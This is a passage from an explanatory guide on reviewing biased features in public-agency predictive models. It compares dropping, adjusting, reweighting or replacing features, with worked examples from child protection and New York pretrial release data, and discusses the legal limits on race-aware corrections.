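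A claimant would still have to connect the label with a protected characteristic. That is easier for a comment about Roma families than for "criminal family background" or "residential instability", which describe people of every ethnicity. Many of the framings that the five D's identify concern poverty, which is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act or the main US civil rights statutes, so an agency's own review is the only safeguard for most of these labels.

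## What to do with a feature that fails review

When a feature fails review, the agency can drop it, alter its values, replace it with a better measure, correct the model's weights, or change what happens to the people the model flags. Dropping the feature, altering its values or correcting the weights does not fix a biased target. If the recorded outcome is wrong for one group, as when spending was used as a measure of illness, the agency should correct that first.

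### Drop the feature

Dropping a feature takes little work and is easy to explain, and it is the obvious choice when the feature is unreliable. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim cites research on models that choose restaurants for food-safety inspections. Those that relied on customer complaints and online reviews sent inspectors to Asian restaurants too often, because the reviews reflected stereotypes about dirty kitchens.

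Removing a feature often lowers accuracy only slightly. Sharma found that removing education from a model that predicts high incomes in California lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. But a small loss can mean that other features carry the same information. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) describes crime models for four cities. The researchers removed features that were closely correlated with the racial make-up of an area, most often poverty, rented housing and household income. Accuracy did not change significantly, but the remaining related features often became much more important to the predictions, so the researchers had to keep removing features.

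In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) found that every input they examined in New York court data, including age and past convictions, was correlated with race. Removing every correlated feature would therefore have left the model with no inputs.

Removing race itself has unpredictable effects too. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested removing protected characteristics in four policy settings. The models became somewhat fairer in two settings, less fair in one and no different in the other. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) points out that removal also makes bias harder to find, because it is spread across many correlated features. An auditor can still look for it by training a simple, readable model to imitate the original model's scores, with race among its inputs. If the imitation gives race any weight, the original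 scores differ by race in a way the other inputs don't fully explain.

*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) proposes checking whether a removal helped by retraining the model without the feature and recalculating a fairness score, which measures whether errors are concentrated in one group. A higher score means the removal helped. The method also tests whether the remaining difference is statistically significant, but in a small group a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few people to detect a difference. Reviewers should repeat the training several times because, as Kim notes, even a different random draw of training records can change an individual's prediction.

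### An invented example of a removal that backfires

Suppose a child-protection agency scores 1,000 families in each of two groups, A and B, and 100 children in each group are in serious danger. Researchers have visited every family, so they know which children are in danger. The agency has enough staff to investigate 400 families. Neighbours report families in group A more readily, so the agency drops "earlier reports" from the model to spare group A needless investigations.

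| | Group A, with the feature | Group A, without it | Group B, with the feature | Group B, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Families flagged** | 250 (25%) | 205 (20.5%) | 150 (15%) | 195 (19.5%) |
| **Flagged, child in danger** | 80 | 55 | 65 | 70 |
| **Flagged, no danger** | 170 | 150 | 85 | 125 |
| **False positive rate** | 19% | 17% | 9% | 14% |
| **False negative rate** | 20% | 45% | 35% | 30% |

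The gap in flags falls from 10 percentage points to 1, but the model now misses 45 endangered children in group A instead of 20. Families in this group rarely see a doctor, so the remaining features, such as hospital visits for injuries, reveal little about their children. The earlier reports were biased, but they were the agency's best information about group A.

In return, 20 fewer families in group A face a needless investigation, but 40 more families in group B do. An agency that checked only the share of each group it flagged would not notice the harm. It should compare both error rates while holding the number of flags constant, then consider whether a better version of the feature, such as a count of confirmed reports, would avoid the trade-off.

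### Alter the feature

The simplest alteration is to cap a feature. A lender could treat every credit history longer than ten years as ten years, so that the feature no longer separates people of 40 from people of 70 but still identifies newcomers to credit. Sharma proposes a more general method, called a feature adjuster:

adjusted value = original value + correction

1. The developer collects group labels for past records, along with the features that passed the proxy test.
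2. A second model learns to calculate a correction for each person from the features that passed. Training rewards corrections that lower the group's highest share in any range of the adjusted feature, and penalises large corrections.
3. The developer trains the main model on the adjusted feature and the other features. Neither model needs group labels to score new people.

If most people in one range belong to the group, the corrections move some people into or out of that range, and the other features help determine whom to move. A setting called the complexity weight controls how heavily training penalises large corrections. A lower weight hides group membership better but reduces accuracy more.

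Sharma tested the adjuster on the education feature, which had failed the proxy test for "some other race", a category that includes about 12% of the people in the data.

| Version of the feature | Highest group share | Gain in AUC compared with removal |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| **With random noise** | 0.256 | 0.0011 |
| **Adjusted by a neural network** | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
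| **Adjusted by decision trees** | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| **Removed** | 0.114 | 0 |

The adjusted versions kept about three-quarters of the feature's value, while adding random noise destroyed most of it and hid group membership less well. On artificial data with strongly predictive proxies, the adjustment methods kept between 68% and 90% of the gain, and every feature that had failed the test passed after adjustment.

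The adjuster hides less information about the group than these results suggest, because the main model also receives the features used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could compute the correction, subtract it and recover the original value, so the full set of features contains as much information about the group as before. Sharma does not claim that an adjusted feature is lawful.

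The method is most useful to a lender that has to justify each feature separately. It is less useful to an agency that wants fairer decisions, because neither a lower group share nor a higher AUC shows that decisions have changed. The method also makes decisions harder to explain, because applicants can check the education level on their file but not a version that a second model has shifted.

### Correct the model's weights

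Yang and Dobbie leave the features alone and change how the model weighs them. They illustrate the problem with 100 imaginary defendants, half of them Black. A model predicts who will fail to appear in court from whether the defendant has a criminal record. Without race in the model, a record adds 0.707 to the predicted risk. With race included, a record adds 0.541 and being Black adds 0.330. The difference arises because Black defendants in the example are more likely to have a record:

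weight without race = weight with race + (weight of race × link between record and race)

0.707 = 0.541 + (0.330 × 0.503)

The last number is the difference between the percentage of defendants with a record who are Black and the percentage of those without one who are Black. Leaving out race therefore makes the model give a record too much weight, and most of the people affected are Black defendants.

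The "colorblinding-inputs" method has two steps:

1. Estimate the weights with race included, so that the weight of a record no longer contains part of the effect of race.
2. When scoring people, give everyone the same value for race, namely the population average. Here that is 0.5, so everyone gets 0.330 × 0.5 = 0.165.

Together with the model's constant of 0.038, this gives a score of about 0.20 to anyone without a record and 0.74 to anyone with one, whatever their race.

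The "minorities-as-whites" method also has two steps:

1. Estimate the weights from White people's records only.
2. Apply those weights to everyone.

| Method | Average predicted risk, White | Average predicted risk, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use race** | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Leave out race** | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| **Colorblinding-inputs** | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| **Minorities-as-whites** | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

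Some gap remains under every method because more Black defendants have records. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) suggests a similar correction in medicine. Developers would train a model with race and ethnicity, then set their contributions to zero before doctors use it.

Yang and Dobbie use only White people's records, reasoning that biased policing may have distorted them less. Ceccon and colleagues weakly support this idea. They falsely relabelled 20% of a disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes as unfavourable, then left that group out of the training data. This narrowed the gap in true positive rates in six of eight comparisons, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

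Weights estimated only from White people's data can also be wrong for everyone else. If police arrest Black people for conduct they overlook in White people, a criminal record is a weaker predictor of a Black defendant's future behaviour, and those weights will overstate the risk. Yang and Dobbie accept that neither method corrects errors in criminal records or in the outcome being predicted.

### What the correction achieved in New York

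Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013. Their sample contained 264,379 cases of Black and White men whom judges had released before trial, and 76% involved Black defendants. They simulated which of these defendants each model would have released.

| Method | Black share of those released, 50% release rate | Missed a court date | Black share of those released, 70% release rate | Missed a court date |
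|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use race** | 63.6% | 8.35% | 69.0% | 10.13% |
| **Leave out race** | 69.5% | 8.38% | 71.8% | 10.20% |
| **Colorblinding-inputs** | 70.4% | 8.40% | 72.2% | 10.23% |
| **Minorities-as-whites** | 70.3% | 8.42% | 71.7% | 10.29% |

The corrections barely reduced accuracy, but they also changed little. At a 50% release rate, leaving out race raised the Black share by 5.9 percentage points, and colorblinding the inputs added only another 0.9 points. At 70%, the minorities-as-whites method did slightly worse than leaving out race.

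Yang and Dobbie estimate that, with half of defendants released, the colorblinding method would have freed 3,500 more Black defendants across the city and led to 76 more missed court dates. Both figures appear to be about double the correct values. They match the percentage changes multiplied by all 379,048 cases in a broader sample, although only half of those defendants would have been released. The corrected figures would be about 1,750 and 38.

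Other models may lose more accuracy than this one did. Its inputs explained less than 5% of the variation in who missed court, so it had little accuracy to lose. The results also predate 2020, when New York ended cash bail and pretrial detention for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies.

### Can a developer lawfully use race to remove its effects?

Both methods require data on race during training, which creates a legal risk in the United States because courts demand an exceptionally strong justification when a government classifies people by race. Yang and Dobbie argue that their methods should not trigger this scrutiny, since two people who differ only in race receive the same score. They reject Prince and Schwarcz's earlier objection that such a process itself explicitly discriminates in order to prevent the effects of discrimination.

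Kim argues that lawyers should ask whether a practice is discrimination at all before asking whether it qualifies as lawful affirmative action. Courts have allowed employers to advertise widely to attract a more diverse pool of applicants, as long as they then choose among them without regard to race. Kim adds that developers make so many reasonable choices that no single correct model exists. A White applicant who scores worse after a correction therefore cannot easily show that the correction took away something they were entitled to.

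Kim reads the law as allowing developers to remove unreliable data or choose a fairer target, even if concern about race prompted the change. Adjusting scores until each group gets a fixed share of favourable decisions is probably unlawful. Using race only during training falls between these cases. Removing a feature because it records police activity is easier to defend than removing the same feature to equalise the results.

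Kim published the article in 2022, when no court had ruled on the exact question. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions the following year, so an agency should get current legal advice before it relies on this argument.

### Replace the feature

The methods so far are attempts to get something useful from a flawed record. An agency can instead measure what it wanted to know, such as a family's unmet needs rather than whether it receives benefits. Yang and Dobbie similarly see no real solution to the flaws in criminal records except to find inputs with less measurement error.

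Replacement takes longer than the other options. Old files do not contain the new information, so the agency must collect it for new cases and wait for their outcomes before it can train a model. Families may also be reluctant to admit hardship if they think the answer will count against them.

The evidence that replacing a feature helps is mostly indirect. The best result came from changing a model's target: when researchers trained a health-care model to predict chronic conditions instead of spending, far more Black patients qualified for help. The study of Indigenous Australian children suggests that features describing context, such as safety and bullying, are informative, and the Californian suicide model shows that young people can choose workable features. Neither shows that such features make a model's errors more equal.

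A strength or a direct measure of need can also mean different things in different groups. Kim cites other researchers' suggestion that unstable housing may predict reoffending less well for minority defendants than for White defendants. Before switching features, the agency should record the old and new ones for the same cases, compare error rates in each group, and repeat the proxy test.

### Change the use, or do not build the model

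*A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022) argues that evaluations too often stop at a model's predictions. It recommends judging the fairness of the whole agency, including what happens to families afterwards.

In the invented example, the original model wrongly flagged 170 families in group A. If a flag leads to an investigation, those families face questions about whether they can keep their children. If it leads instead to an offer of childcare that they can refuse, the main cost of a wrong flag is money. The agency could then keep "earlier reports" in the model and still find the 80 endangered children in group A.

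This works only if the offer is voluntary. Staff should not record a refusal as a lack of cooperation, and developers should exclude records of the help from the next model, or families who accept it will look riskier. Some of the 80 families will refuse, so the agency still has to investigate specific reports of harm. An agency could test whether children do better under such a policy by offering help to a random selection of flagged families and comparing the results.

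Sometimes the agency should not build the model. If it has enough childcare for every family that asks, it does not need to rank them. It should also stop if it cannot check the target independently, or if every version of the model still fails. Kim notes that US discrimination law usually leaves organisations free to abandon a model, except in unusual cases where people have relied on it, such as employees who spent months studying for a promotion test.

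An agency that rejects a model should measure its staff's decisions by the same standards, because those decisions can also be unfair. When Amsterdam stopped using its model, it went back to relying on caseworkers whose decisions were biased.

### What the review record should contain

Another reviewer should be able to repeat the test from the written record and reach the same result, or see exactly where they disagree.

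| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| **Model** | Version, training period, threshold, and what happens to people it flags |
| **Feature and target** | Exact definitions, sources, and how missing values are treated |
| **Groups** | Number of people in each, and whether labels came from asking, observation or inference |
| **Proxy test** | Base rate, required strength of evidence, threshold, number and size of ranges, smallest range counted, and allowance for chance |
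| **Result** | Highest group share, its strength of evidence, and the AUC for predicting the group from all features together |
| **Options tried** | Flags and both error rates for each group, before and after, with the number of flags held constant |
| **Decision** | Who made it, why, who disagreed, and whether community reviewers had a veto |
| **Next test** | A date, and the events that would bring it forward |

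The source of the group labels matters because inferred race can distort an audit. Xin and colleagues advise using tests based on inferred race to find problems rather than as a final measure of discrimination.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile" that could accompany the record. Its three numbers are the difference between the groups' shares of the data, the difference between groups in how well a model separates good outcomes from bad ones, and the AUC for predicting group membership. All three come from the agency's own files, so they cannot replace an independent check of the target.

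### When to repeat the test

A model can behave differently in use than it did in testing, as Amsterdam found when its model's bias reversed direction. The agency should repeat the review whenever developers retrain the model or change a feature, and whenever managers change the threshold or the consequences of a flag. It should also repeat the review when recording practices or the population changes, because either can change what a feature reveals.

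It should also set a fixed date, since gradual changes may not trigger any of these. A year is a reasonable default, though that is a judgement, and the number of cases matters as much as the time. If the model misses about 30% of cases in each of two groups, and each group has 100 people with the outcome, the measured difference between their false negative rates is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. With 1,000 such people in each group, the uncertainty falls to about 4 points. A small agency may have to combine several years of results, and meanwhile its staff can read the files of the people the model missed.
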